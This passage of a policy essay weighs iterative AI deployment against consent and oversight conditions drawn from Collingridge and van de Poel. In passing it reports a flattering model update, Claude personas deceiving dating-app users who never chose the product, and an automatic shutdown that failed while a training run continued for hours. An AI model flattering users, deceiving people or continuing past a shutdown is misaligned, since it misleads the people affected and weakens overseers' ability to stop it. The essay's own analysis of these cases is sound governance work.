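| Alternatives kept open | Partly. Customers can choose among suppliers, but most suppliers are developing the same kind of system. | Mostly. No outsider depends on the model yet, though its developer may. |
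| Critics with power to stop | Weak. Courts, schools and legislatures can intervene, usually after the harm. | Weaker. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, and invited assessors cannot block it. |

In Collingridge's cases, heavy investment went together with long construction times and expensive remedies, so the whole technology was hard to change. AI developers, by contrast, can replace a model in a day but have to keep their data centres busy for years, so they can correct a choice of model much more easily than a decision to go on building larger ones. Limited deployment doesn't make that decision easier to reverse, because the money is already spent when the trial begins. It may even add to the pressure to earn the money back, since an expensive model earns little until the developer releases it widely.

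The evidence is thinnest on how much harm mistakes cause. We know only about faults that someone found and a company or journalist made public, and undiscovered ones could be worse. Most of the evidence on limited deployment comes from OpenAI's accounts of a few incidents in 2026. No one has measured how often businesses switch suppliers, so the conclusion about alternatives is also tentative.

Doing well on some conditions also does not make up for doing badly on another. A short lead time for the next model helps when errors are small and frequent, but it hardly matters if a single error could be fatal.

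Of these conditions, governments could most directly change whether critics have the power to stop a project. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, controlling a hazard takes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. The assessors now working inside OpenAI have the technical competence but no authority to stop a project. Courts have that authority, but they usually need someone else to explain the technology and may wait years for a case. Pachocki's proposal for mandatory standards, enforced by auditors or public agencies, would combine competence with authority.

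Critics could have the right to block a release or demand a withdrawal without anyone having the right to insist that a model stay available. This would avoid the problem with GPT-4o, whose admirers would have used a veto over withdrawal to keep a harmful model available. It would sometimes deprive people of something useful, but a delay is easier to undo than a release.

### An experiment on the public

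Even a mistake that society survives may harm people who never agreed to the risk. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi raised this objection to OpenAI's approach in a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. Altman had just told software developers that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to deal with AI's safety problems. Mizrahi replied that nobody would accept this from a drug company, which must test a medicine on volunteers who have given informed consent, and show that it is safe and effective, before selling it to the public. He wanted technology companies to meet the same requirements.

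OpenAI's later models improved because of what people had experienced with earlier ones, so Mizrahi went too far in writing that repeated release does nothing for safety. Drug companies also keep learning after a medicine goes on sale, through further studies in larger populations. Unlike a drug company, though, an AI company can usually decide for itself that its product is ready for the public.

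An early dispute over consent involved Koko, a company offering mental health services. *Shaping the Emerging Norms of Using Large Language Models in Social Computing* (2023) recounts that in January 2023 Koko tested responses written by GPT-3 on thousands of its users. After a co-founder described the test on Twitter, people questioned how Koko had obtained informed consent and whether AI belonged in such a service. The test most affected Koko's users, who had come for emotional support.

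In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing any technology with little operating experience behind it amounts to an experiment on society. He starts from Collingridge's dilemma and, like Collingridge, prefers introducing a technology gradually over trying to predict its effects. He then asks when such an experiment is acceptable.

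Individual consent is not enough, for three reasons. Nobody can identify everyone a new technology might affect. If each of them had to agree, any one person could veto something that would greatly benefit everyone else. And consent is supposed to be informed, but information about a new technology's risks may not exist yet. The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger had earlier proposed that a representative group consent on the public's behalf. Van de Poel points out that they left it unclear whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, any one member could veto the technology, and if a majority is enough, the result is hardly informed consent.

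He therefore went back to the principles behind consent. He took the requirements of three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted them to technology. His sixteen conditions concern avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them fairly, and several are awkward for AI developers.

The first condition is that experimenters should use every other reasonable way of learning about the risks before they involve the public. OpenAI did not meet it in April 2025, when it released the flattering update without testing for flattery. The condition becomes stricter as laboratory methods improve. Now that developers can replay old conversations with an unreleased model, they have less excuse for letting users discover everyday faults.

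Experimenters should also contain the risks as far as reasonably possible and scale up in deliberate steps. Limited deployment is a serious attempt at both, but OpenAI's isolation measures failed more than once in 2026. Astra also went from first warning to general sale in five weeks, which left little time to learn between steps.

Someone must be able and willing to stop the experiment. OpenAI showed some willingness by pausing training twice that year. Its ability was less certain, because in September the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for hours. Van de Poel also wants it to be clear who is responsible for monitoring the experiment and stopping it. That is harder to arrange when one company builds the model and another, such as Koko, deploys it.

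The conditions on autonomy are the furthest from current practice. The subjects should know about the experiment, have some influence over how it runs and be able to leave it, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. After the April update, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to its models, which helps subjects know about the experiment. European rules require developers to report on their most advanced models to a public office, but reporting the risks does not meet the condition of democratic approval.

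Van de Poel treats each condition on his list as a duty that a weightier moral reason can override, so a developer that fails to meet some of them may still be justified. One of the conditions gives developers some support. It draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that trying to prevent every foreseeable risk can leave people less able to cope with surprises. By this reasoning, a public that has dealt with weak AI models may handle stronger ones better.

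### People who never chose the product

Developers answer the complaint about consent by saying that people choose to use these products and can stop whenever they like. They also argue that secrecy would be worse, because if companies kept their models to themselves, the public would have no experience of the technology and little basis for deciding how to regulate it. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, adds that some harm is inevitable while society learns, because rules for managing known risks cannot prevent outcomes nobody could have known about.

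The first reply works reasonably well for an adult who uses ChatGPT to draft letters. It is weaker for someone in a mental health crisis, and van de Poel asks for extra protection for vulnerable people. It fails completely for people who are not users. The people on dating apps who unknowingly talked to Claude's invented personas had not chosen to use Claude and could not stop, because they didn't know it was there. Hugging Face had no say in the test that ended up in its systems.

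The Hugging Face case also slightly supports the developers' argument, because it shows that a model can harm outsiders even when it is kept private. A company that kept all its models private might tell outsiders even less.

But a company has options between selling a model and hiding it. In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 while withholding the full version. Solaiman and colleagues report that OpenAI discussed the model's effects with companies that disinformation campaigns might target and with activists working on online abuse. These people had a stake in the outcome even if they never used the model. OpenAI was still free to ignore them. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology that looks back at early nuclear weapons, biotechnology and lie detectors, concludes that self-policing by technical experts is never enough.

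Non-users can't each have a veto, so someone has to represent them. Elected legislatures have the best claim to do this, but they cannot examine a new model every few months. They could set limits in law and authorize a public agency, acting within those limits, to refuse a release. The agency would also need authority over developers' internal use of a model, which can harm outsiders before the model has any customers.
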